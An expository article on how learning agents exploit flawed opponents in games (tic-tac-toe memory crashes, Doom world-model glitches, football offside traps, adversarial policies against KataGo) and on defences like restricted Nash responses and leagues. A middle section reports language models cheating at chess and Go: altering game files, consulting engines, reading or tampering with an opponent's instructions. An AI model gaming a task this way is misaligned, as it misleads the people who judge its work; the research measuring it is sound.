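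In StarCraft, the researchers noticed the handover only when they looked at how the agents behaved. They could have an earlier warning if the training software recorded how often each unit acts on the policy's orders. If this number fell while the reward rose, that would suggest the reward was coming from something other than those orders.

### Tic-tac-toe: crashing the other programs

A learning system can also win by making the opposing program fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered from researchers, describes a 1997 contest in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away, which made its opponents run out of memory, crash, and forfeit.

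The program was a neural network evolved by a method that tests a population of networks, keeps those that score well and makes new ones from them with random changes. Its rivals were the other students' entries, most of which used conventional search through possible moves. Nobody had written these entries as training opponents, but like the scripts in earlier sections, they had a fixed weakness.

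The network could make such distant moves because its output units used an exponential function, which let it specify a very wide range of coordinates. As a rough illustration, suppose the coordinate is eˣ, where x is the signal inside the network. A signal of 3 means a cell about 20 squares away, and a signal of 10 means a cell about 22,000 squares away. A fairly small change in the signal could therefore put the network's opening move far beyond where a person would think of playing.

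The other programs enlarged their stored board to include each new move. If a program stores a full square grid at one byte per cell, a stone 22,000 cells away both horizontally and vertically requires almost 500 million bytes, much more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied cells would have needed a few bytes for the same stone. The students who wrote the other programs presumably assumed that all play would happen in one area, which is reasonable because a stone far from the others doesn't help make five in a row.

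Against a program that didn't crash, the distant stone would just waste a turn, so evolution could favour it only if some of the network's practice opponents also crashed. The anecdote omits which programs these were. Every cell exists on an infinite board, so the distant moves seem to have been legal under the rules of tic-tac-toe, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls them "non-existent".

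### Doom: monsters that never fire

Dharna and colleagues describe a stranger way of disabling opponents, from 2018 work by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a small network to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. During training, the network played only inside a world model's predictions of the game, as some of the Pong agents did.

An early version of the player found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the player made it disappear by moving a certain way. Nothing like this can happen in Doom. The player's movements took the world model into situations unlike those it had learned from, where its predictions were wrong. The player also received the world model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to a game engine's memory.

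The world model's predictions determined everything the monsters did, so they had no bad tactics to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will fail in the actual game, whereas the tic-tac-toe move worked against real programs.

### Language models against a chess engine

The agents described so far found their exploits by trial and error during training. In a study that TIME reported in February 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, tested whether language models would also find exploits when given a task in words. The researchers told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human or any of the models. The models had access to the computer running the game, and some altered the game's files instead of trying to win by playing chess.

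Each model played hundreds of games. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and succeeded in 6%. In one losing game, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". DeepSeek R1 tried to cheat in 11% of its games and never succeeded. No other model tried without hints from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after hints, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried.

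The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, said that companies change their models without announcing it, so the same test could give different results later. o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary tests, but the rate later dropped and the researchers left those earlier results out. R1's measured success rate may be too low, because heavy demand made its service unstable during the study and it had less thinking time.

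The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have caused the cheating. o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models trained with it on a large scale, and Ladish argues that rewarding a model for solving hard problems trains it to be relentless. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and did not cheat. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thinks OpenAI may have tightened the guardrails on those two models.

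An evolved program with no understanding of language did something comparable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how it deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring software gave perfect marks to every program in its population. The program had no instructions to misread, so the deletion was an accident that scored well. A language model receives instructions in words and knows the rules of chess, so its behaviour is harder to excuse and the exact wording of its instructions matters.

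### How the wording changes the result

In the chess study, the researchers told some models that Stockfish was exceptionally strong. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, this took GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost never cheating to cheating in more than two thirds of games.

This has at least two possible explanations. The description may have made an honest win look hopeless, so that cheating seemed the only way to complete the task. Or the models may have taken it as a hint that the researchers were interested in something other than chess, as a human could reasonably do if given a computer and told to beat an unbeatable engine.

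Another 2026 chess test, by Dean Valentine, asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether they could use a chess engine. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test and tried to remove the ambiguity by replacing that instruction with one about showing chess ability against other players. Cheating fell sharply. Some of the apparent cheating under the first wording may therefore have come from agents understanding the task differently.

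In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect from describing the opponent. They told five models that the opponent was another language model and described it as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, the description changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error. These experiments used newer models and different games, including Battleship, with only 5 to 15 runs for each combination of model, game and description.

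The two findings may be compatible. The models cannot beat Stockfish, but they can beat a Battleship opponent however it is described. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more on single-player puzzles as the puzzles became harder. The actual difficulty of winning may therefore matter more than how the opponent is described, although nobody has tested both with the same models in the same game.

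In the same puzzles, an explicit ban on cheating lowered the cheating rate for all five models but did not bring it to zero. Phan and colleagues also found that a reminder to be honest could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly worse when told to submit its own work.

### What newer models do

CheatBench includes games of chess and Go in which the model starts from a favourable position against another language model. A strong engine is accessible, and any attempt to use it counts as cheating. The table gives the results for nine models. The last column averages results across ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and programming.

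| Model | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over all ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

These rates are not comparable with the 37% for o1-preview, because in 2025 the models had almost no chance of winning honestly, while in CheatBench they start with an advantage. Asking an engine for moves is also milder than altering the game's files. But the high rates are more striking because these models cheated in games they had a fair chance of winning.

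A model's behavior at board games poorly predicts its behavior elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but has one of the highest averages in the table. Cheating rates also depend on the software through which a model uses files and tools. The results in the table come from each company's own software. When Phan and colleagues switched to a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate at board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell by more than half.

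Roth and colleagues tested a form of cheating aimed directly at the opponent. In eight two-player games, a model could find the opponent's private instructions in a file, or edit a file to insert text into what the opponent saw. Each run consisted of three games in a row. The twelve models read the instructions in an average of 17.5% of runs, with rates ranging from zero for five of the models to 60% for GLM-5.1. They interfered with what the opponent saw in an average of 3.8% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

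It is unclear whether models cheat more as they improve. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models on four tasks, none of them a board game. The older models found fewer opportunities to cheat and took fewer of those they found. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, covers tests of hacking skill in which a model may break into some systems but not others. Every model tried to cheat at times, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability.

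### Wins inside and outside the rules

The language models that altered the files won outside the rules of chess. A chess player who rearranged the pieces during a game would lose it or be thrown out of the tournament. The football teams won within the rules, since the offside trap is legal.

The other cases are harder to classify. Playing a distant stone is a legal move in tic-tac-toe, but winning because the opponent runs out of memory is possible only between computers. The rules of football and StarCraft don't cover whether a neural network or a script controls a player. That was a condition of the experiment, and the learned policies had no information about it, because the software let them hand control to a script and the reward was the same either way.

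The difference affects how researchers can detect an exploit. A test against a held-out opponent can expose an agent that relies on an offside trap, because a team that stays onside gives away no free kicks. The test would not expose an agent that alters the record of the game, since the opponent's moves no longer decide the result. It could also miss an agent that hands its team over to the game's AI, because the team will do about as well against a new enemy as that AI does, which might look like general skill.

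For chess, a more reliable check is to record the moves separately, where the agent cannot change them, and have another program replay the game from the start. The replay would reveal any position that the moves could not have produced. It would not reveal that a model had used a chess engine for help, because every move would still be legal. To catch that, researchers need a record of everything the agent did on the computer during the game.

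## Football and other games by self-play: weaknesses without a script

The usual way to keep a policy from exploiting a script is self-play, which replaces the scripted opponent with a copy of the policy being trained. In football and other games, self-play has produced much stronger players than training against scripts has. But these players have weaknesses too, and an opponent can learn to exploit them once the policy is no longer being trained.

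### Both teams run upfield

One group trained a single neural network to control both teams in eleven-a-side Google Research Football. The network had one output for each player on a team. Early in training, it learned the offside trap that other policies had used against the built-in script.

This time, the opponents used it too. In the most extreme case, which the researchers called the "phalanx", all the players of both teams ran to the far side of the pitch, where any attempt to pass led to an offside. The obvious answer is to dribble the ball forward instead of passing, but the network had not learned to do this. Its players began to avoid touching the ball.

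The researchers' explanation is that a team that won the ball back was often caught offside straight afterwards, so touching the ball looked like a bad move. They also suspect that the network's memory contributed, because it covered only the last four frames. Four frames after a pass, the network no longer had the positions that decide who is offside, and its players sometimes left alone a ball they could have taken and scored from. A full match has 3,000 steps and lasts five minutes, so if each frame is one step, the memory covered 0.4 seconds.

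The copy did change in response, as it should in self-play, but avoiding the ball prevents offside calls as well as staying onside does and is easier to learn. The researchers considered the tactic immature and expected more training and a better learning algorithm to replace it. They published video clips but no win rates, so it is hard to say how badly the network played overall.

### A stronger football team

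A later system, TiZero, provides a partial test of that prediction. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained this football team from scratch for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips. One network controls all ten outfield players, and a simple rule controls the goalkeeper. Unlike the phalanx network, TiZero can carry information forward through a match, and its inputs flag teammates who may be offside.

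Training began with a curriculum of ten increasingly difficult levels. At the first, the players started close to the opposing goal and faced slow opponents, so even clumsy players sometimes scored. At later levels, the players started farther back and the opponents were faster. At each level, the opponent was a copy of the agent from the level before.

After the last level, training alternated between two kinds of self-play. In the first, TiZero played its most recent saved version in 80% of matches and older versions in the rest. In the second, it played the whole collection of saved versions, meeting version j with a probability proportional to

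(1 − p_j)²

where p_j is TiZero's chance of beating that version. An opponent that TiZero beats half the time therefore comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten. This keeps old opponents in training if they are still dangerous, which should stop the policy from forgetting how to beat them.

TiZero won 85% of its test matches and averaged about 19 passes per match, compared with 11.5 for the built-in script at its hard setting. Its players had clearly stopped bunching together in a phalanx. But Lin and colleagues also gave small rewards for keeping the ball and for passes that led to goals, so longer training may not fully explain the change.

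### Searching for positions that TiZero plays badly

A policy with a high win rate can still play some positions very badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* introduced MADRID, a method that searches for such positions, and applied it to TiZero. Each position specifies where the ball and all 20 outfield players start. Play continues from there until someone scores or 128 steps (about 13 seconds) have passed.

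Failing to score from a position is only a mistake if a better team would have scored. MADRID therefore measures regret, the difference between the best possible result and the result TiZero gets. Nobody knows the best possible policy for football, so the researchers used 51 reference policies in its place. These were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the three built-in bots. For reference policy R and TiZero T, the estimated regret is

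regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. Both terms use TiZero as the opponent, so the formula compares how R and TiZero do from the same position against the same team. The regret is 1 if R scores and TiZero neither scores nor concedes, or if TiZero concedes and R neither scores nor concedes. The maximum is 2, when R scores from a position in which TiZero concedes. Because the simulator includes chance, the researchers averaged four attempts from each position.

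The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each position to a cell by where the ball starts. For each cell and reference policy, it stores the position with the highest regret so far. It then repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and measures the regret again. If the new position has a higher regret than the one stored in its cell, it replaces the stored one. After 5,000 rounds, the search had found positions with high regret all over the pitch.

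In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and about 70% of the time the reference policy scored against it.

The search kept only the worst positions it could find, so these percentages don't mean that TiZero plays badly in 90% of football positions. Luck may also inflate the percentages, because an average over four attempts is noisy and a search that always keeps the highest average will keep some positions where TiZero was just unlucky. Replaying each stored position many more times would show how large this effect is. Some of the positions may also never arise in a real match.

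The videos are more informative than the percentages. The researchers describe eleven kinds of failure, including these:

- TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, while the reference policy ran towards the goal and scored.
- They shot into their own goal without any pressure from the other team.
- They hesitated in front of the goal until the goalkeeper took the ball, in positions where the built-in bots shot at once and scored.
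- Three defenders failed to stop a single slow-moving opponent, who walked past them and scored.

A short memory can't explain TiZero's passes to offside teammates. The players' current positions are enough to tell who is offside, and TiZero's inputs also flag those teammates.

The slow runner is the failure most like an exploit of a script. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and they defend by blocking opponents instead of tackling them. In self-play, the recent copies of TiZero presumably sprinted all the time too, so the habit was safe there, and its defenders had little practice against slower players.

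MADRID places the players directly in a bad position, so it does not show that a real opponent could bring that position about. Training a new opponent to beat the policy from the normal start of a game is a more demanding test.

### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this test on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play to compete in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts, for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

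Like a script, a frozen policy chooses its actions with fixed probabilities, so the new opponent is in effect playing a single-player game. Gleave and colleagues call the result an adversarial policy, which wins by making a particular opponent play badly.

In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

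Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of games, as did one that didn't move at all, so the adversarial blocker's particular positions mattered. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by giving the runner a fixed, typical position for it. The runner now won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of their games. Seeing the adversarial blocker had made the runner fall, whereas the Pong policies failed when their opponent was hidden.

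The method worked less well in other contests. A sumo wrestler loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One of the three frozen wrestlers fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged robots with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more ways to mislead an opponent that observes more about the adversary's body.

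They also retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, which cut the blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the retrained runner and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker won at least as often as the first, this time by lying in the way and tripping the runner. That is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, so the retraining had helped somewhat, but the runner was still easy to beat.

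### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially good at their contests, and a stronger policy might have no such weaknesses. Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The size of the search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

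Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run its network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, those stones kept KataGo from scoring that territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so these wins depended largely on a technicality.

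The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, whose wins would count under any rules. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't respond in time. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Even at 10 million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

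The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so these players form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attack also works against several other top programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

A policy trained by self-play learns only from the positions that its own games produce, so it can fall short of the Nash equilibrium, unexploitable by any opponent, that an idealised form of self-play would reach. KataGo's developer, David Wu, describes an example in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to handle them, and what it knows about other large groups doesn't carry over well. Both sides in self-play also have the same blind spot, so neither exploits it. TiZero's trouble with slow runners may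 have the same cause.

### Defences in Go

Wu responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant parts of the board. Wu had suggested that KataGo found large rings hard to judge because its convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods.

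The original attacker won few or no games against the defended programs. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers and found a cyclic attack that worked against each program, even with a large search.

| Defence | Wins for a new cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

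The rows do not rank the defences fairly, because the transformer program was a much weaker player in this test. It needs about 32,000 visits to play at the level of top humans, whereas Tseng and colleagues put a late-2023 version of KataGo above that level at only 64. The transformer's result still shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

Attackers tend to find a way around each new defence, as they did with the first. One attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that this fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu then added positions from this attack to the training, but the next attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

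Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to the cyclic attack. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the repetition rule is in force. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so self-play does little to teach the network when it does. A larger search helps much more here than against the cyclic attack, because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

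The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also takes much less computing power than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but that would require a way of finding them that uses much less computing power.

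KataGo moved to a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results against cyclic attacks. The new network is far stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues trained, so it may resist these attacks better, but their result is a reason not to assume so. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview, lists circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of Go programs.

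An opponent can thus exploit a frozen policy in the same way as a script, however well the policy plays against everyone else.

### What self-play improved

Weaknesses in learned policies are usually much harder to find than those in scripts. Training KataGo took more than 15,000 GPU-days, and training the cyclic attack against it took up to 14% as much, or roughly 2,000 GPU-days. Song and colleagues needed about five hours on one machine to beat the football script most of the time. The games and machines differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large. It is smaller for the adversary that made KataGo pass too early, which took about 20 GPU-days to train.

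Ratings in the public football league suggest that self-play also produces policies that do better against unfamiliar opponents. A 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, provides further evidence. More than 1,000 teams took part, and their entries played each other in the simulator's single-player mode, so exploiting a scripted opponent's mistakes would not have been enough to win.

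The winner, WeKick, learned partly by imitation and partly by playing in a league of learned policies, a broader form of self-play. liveinparis' *Google Research Football Competition*, the published code of another team, reports that its agent learned by self-play from scratch and came 6th of 1,141. One hand-written program also did well, coming 35th. The contest shows that self-play can produce a winner, but it doesn't separate the effect of self-play from the effects of imitation, computing power or good engineering.

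Lin and colleagues later compared WeKick with TiZero and several hand-written programs.

| Program | How it was made | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | Curriculum and self-play | 85.0% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| WeKick | Imitation and league training | 26.8% | 29.0% | 44.2% |
| Two Kaggle entries | Hand-written rules | 23.1% and 22.7% | 28.7% and 27.8% | 48.2% and 49.5% |
| Built-in script, hard | Hand-written rules | 15.6% | 24.8% | 59.6% |

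WeKick's lead over the two hand-written entries is surprisingly small for a contest winner. TiZero's lead is much larger, but Lin and colleagues' ratings used a pool of opponents that included earlier versions of TiZero, which it had practised against. On a public leaderboard, a more independent check, TiZero ranked first in October 2022 and won 95.8% of its matches.

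## Training against varied opponents and limiting the risk of exploitation

A best response to one script may lose heavily to other opponents, while an equilibrium policy fails to exploit many of the script's mistakes. Several training methods compromise between the two. Some vary the opponents during training, and others limit how much the policy can lose. They differ in what they assume about the opponents the policy will meet later.

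### Mixing and randomising scripts

The simplest change is to write several scripts and pick one at random for each game. Training then maximises the policy's average score against them, which makes sense if future opponents will resemble these scripts in about the same proportions.

Training against a mixture of scripts does not necessarily make the policy less exploitable. The rock-paper-scissors script from the first section plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Suppose a second script plays paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. If a game lasts one round, the learner can't tell which script it is facing, so the pair is equivalent to a single script that plays rock 3/8 of the time, paper 3/8 and scissors 1/4. The best response is still to always play paper, which earns 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8 a round, half as much as before, and is just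 as exploitable. In longer games, the learner can work out which script it faces, so it can earn more by watching the opponent's moves.

Adding random moves to a single script has a similar limit. If the script replaces a fraction η of its moves with random ones, always playing paper earns (1 − η)/4 a round. The gain shrinks as η grows, but paper remains the best response until the script is completely random. Random moves are more useful against exploits that need an exact sequence of events, such as the memorised timetables in StarCraft.

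A mixture also protects only against flaws that its scripts do not share. If CautiousAgent were added to the training opponents in Pommerman, a policy would gain less from careless bombs, but CautiousAgent uses the same pathfinding as SimpleAgent, so a trick that beat the pathfinding would work against both. Scripts by different programmers can also share habits, which makes a large set of them less varied than its size suggests. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of 30 of their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. It predicted 69% of moves correctly in games between those bots and 56% in games between the other 13, compared with 33% for random guessing.

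### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed training against an opponent that is only partly scripted. In each game, the opponent follows the known script with probability q and otherwise uses any strategy it can to beat the learner. The learner does not know which kind of opponent it is facing. Both sides adjust until neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the learner's resulting policy is called a restricted Nash response.

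If q is 1, this is just the best response to the script, and if q is 0, it is an equilibrium policy. For values in between, let g be a policy's average score against the script and e its exploitability. In a game whose value is zero, such as rock-paper-scissors, the restricted Nash response is the policy with the highest value of

q × g − (1 − q) × e

The second term appears because the free opponent will find the reply that is worst for the learner. The last three columns below give this total for three policies.

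| Policy | Gain (g) | Risk (e) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 1/6 | 1/3 | −0.08 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.19 |

Going from the first policy to the second adds 1/6 to the gain and 1/3 to the risk, or 0.5 of gain per unit of risk. Going from the second to the third adds 1/12 to the gain and 2/3 to the risk, or 0.125 of gain per unit of risk.

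The first step gains more for the risk it adds because it replaces scissors, the worst move against this script, with paper, the best. The second step has to replace rock, which breaks even against the script and protects the learner from an opponent who plays scissors. Each replacement in the second step therefore gains half as much as one in the first and adds twice as much risk.

A step is worthwhile if its gain per unit of risk is more than (1 − q)/q, so the first step is worthwhile when q is above 2/3 and the second when q is above 8/9. If the free opponent plays more than one game in nine, always playing paper is no longer the best choice. Random noise does not have that effect unless it replaces the script entirely.

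Johanson and colleagues prove that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability e, no policy with exploitability e or less scores higher against the script. Such a policy would lose no more than e to the free opponent and do better against the script, so its total would be higher and the learner would have switched to it. A designer can therefore decide how large a loss is acceptable and adjust q until the policy meets that limit. The method assumes that the known script is fairly likely to appear again, but allows for an opponent that does anything else.

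### Restricted Nash responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven existing poker programs. They chose q so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand.

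The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven targets. The first number in each cell is the result against the target. The second number, calculated from the published results, is the average against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium player.

| Target | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | +2170 / −472 | +582 / +7 | +93 / +51 |
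| A80 | +1048 / −318 | +293 / +11 | +41 / +58 |
| PsOpti4 | +137 / −167 | +85 / +37 | +36 / +59 |
| S1239 | +106 / −11 | +111 / +52 | +70 / +54 |

The best responses did very badly against programs other than their targets. All six best responses to the other programs lost even to A60, a failed experiment that any competent player should beat.

The restricted responses avoided these losses, but they gave up almost three quarters of the possible profit from A60 and A80, the two weakest programs, and earned much less than the near-equilibrium player from the other opponents. Against S1239, a much stronger program, the restricted response kept all the profit. Averaged over all eight opponents, the seven restricted responses won between 43 and 78 millibets a hand, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium player. The method is therefore most useful when the player is likely to face the target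 opponent.

Johanson and colleagues also combined four restricted responses in one player, which chose among them during a 1,000-hand match according to how well each was doing. They tested it against two programs that other developers had entered in a 2006 competition. The combined player won more from these programs than the near-equilibrium player did, while a similar player built from best responses did poorly.

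The exploitability limit holds only in the simplified game the researchers could solve, which had about 6 billion states, compared with nearly 10¹⁸ in the full game. They also needed a good model of each target, typically built from 5 million recorded hands. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) describes a later version of the method that works with much less data.

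### Winnings and exploitability among the 43 bots

The rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues scores a player's winnings and exploitability separately. Winnings are the player's average points per 1,000-round match against a randomly chosen bot. The researchers measure exploitability as the most that any one of the 43 bots wins from the player. They rank players by winnings minus exploitability.

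Their best learner, PopRL, extends the idea of the restricted Nash response to many scripts. In some matches it faces one of the bots, and in the rest it faces a second learner of the same kind, which looks for weaknesses in its play. PopRL also trains to identify which opponent it is facing.

| Player | Winnings | Exploitability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (hand-written) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
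| Iocaine Powder (hand-written) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Best method that learns only during a match | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Random moves | 0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

No opponent can exploit random moves, so the 9.3 in the last row is mostly due to chance, because it is the largest of 43 noisy averages. PopRL's 11.0 is barely higher. Another method, designed to approach the equilibrium, was also hard to exploit but won almost nothing from the bots.

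PopRL's scores probably overstate its strength, because its winnings and exploitability were measured with the same 43 bots it trained against. In the earlier held-out test, a similar learner's winnings fell by almost half against new bots, and practice at identifying opponents recovered only 11 to 16 points a match. Training new opponents against PopRL would test its exploitability better. When the exploitability of the bots themselves was measured, the other bots found only about 75% as much as trained opponents did.

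### Populations and leagues of learned opponents

Few games have 43 scripts available, so researchers usually build a population out of learned policies. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes common ways to do this. Fictitious self-play trains a policy against the average of its opponent's past strategies so that it can still beat them. This method wastes training time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which was used to train TiZero, avoids this by favouring the harder opponents.

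A league also trains policies specifically to counter the others. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II through a league of strategies and counter-strategies that all kept adapting.

These methods assume that future opponents will play roughly as the population does. Saved copies of one policy give little assurance of this, because they often share blind spots, such as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups. Opponents trained specifically to beat the policy are more likely to find such a weakness, but only if their training is long and varied enough.

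Training against older copies of a policy can also slow learning. In Patwa's card game, a policy that trained against saved copies won 40.6% of games against the Smart script, about three percentage points fewer than one that trained against its current self. It also did slightly worse against the two weaker scripts. Patwa suggests that saved copies offer broader practice but a less useful challenge at each stage. The differences are small, and none of the three scripts was designed to exploit the policy. A more varied population should help most against opponents that are.

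Another option is to mix finished policies. St-Pierre and colleagues use Nash mixtures, whose proportions give the best worst-case result against a list of opposing policies. The guarantee covers only the policies on that list and mixtures of them.

### Learning to adapt quickly

The methods so far produce a policy that is ready to use. L2E, short for "Learning to Exploit", instead produces a starting point from which a policy can quickly learn to beat a new opponent. Suppose θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and J_i(θ) for its average reward against opponent i. After a few games against that opponent, the network takes a small learning step of size α:

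θ_i = θ + α∇J_i(θ)

The gradient ∇J_i(θ) is the direction of change in θ that raises the reward fastest. Training then chooses the θ that maximises the sum of J_i(θ_i) over all opponents. The network is therefore rewarded for how well it plays after adapting, and it may play poorly before that.

The training opponents are also learned. One procedure trains an opponent to do well even after the network has adapted to it. Another rewards new opponents for playing differently from existing ones. In tests on a football game, removing the first procedure made adaptation less steady, and removing both made it worse still.

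Wu and colleagues tested L2E in Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, allowing three learning steps against each new opponent. L2E won an average of 1.34 a game against a player that always calls, while the next best method roughly broke even. Against a near-equilibrium player, L2E lost only 0.03, while the other methods lost at least 0.36. The exception was a player that moves at random, against which L2E won 0.42 and a more general adaptation method won 1.27. That method had trained on hand-specified and random opponents, so this kind of player was probably familiar to it.

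In rock-paper-scissors, L2E's policy was close to always playing paper after three steps against an opponent that always plays rock. It adapted much faster than a network that started at the equilibrium, but any opponent could then exploit it by switching to scissors. L2E therefore relies on a new opponent allowing some practice games and then continuing to play the same way, and it does not limit how much an opponent that changes its play could win.

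In the 43-bot benchmark, one method that learned only during each match became easier to exploit as it took more previous rounds into account, because reacting to more of the opponent's behaviour gave the opponent more ways to mislead it. When it considered the previous round, its winnings rose from 67 to 178 and its exploitability from 35 to 91. With two previous rounds, its winnings slipped to 171 and its exploitability reached 155.

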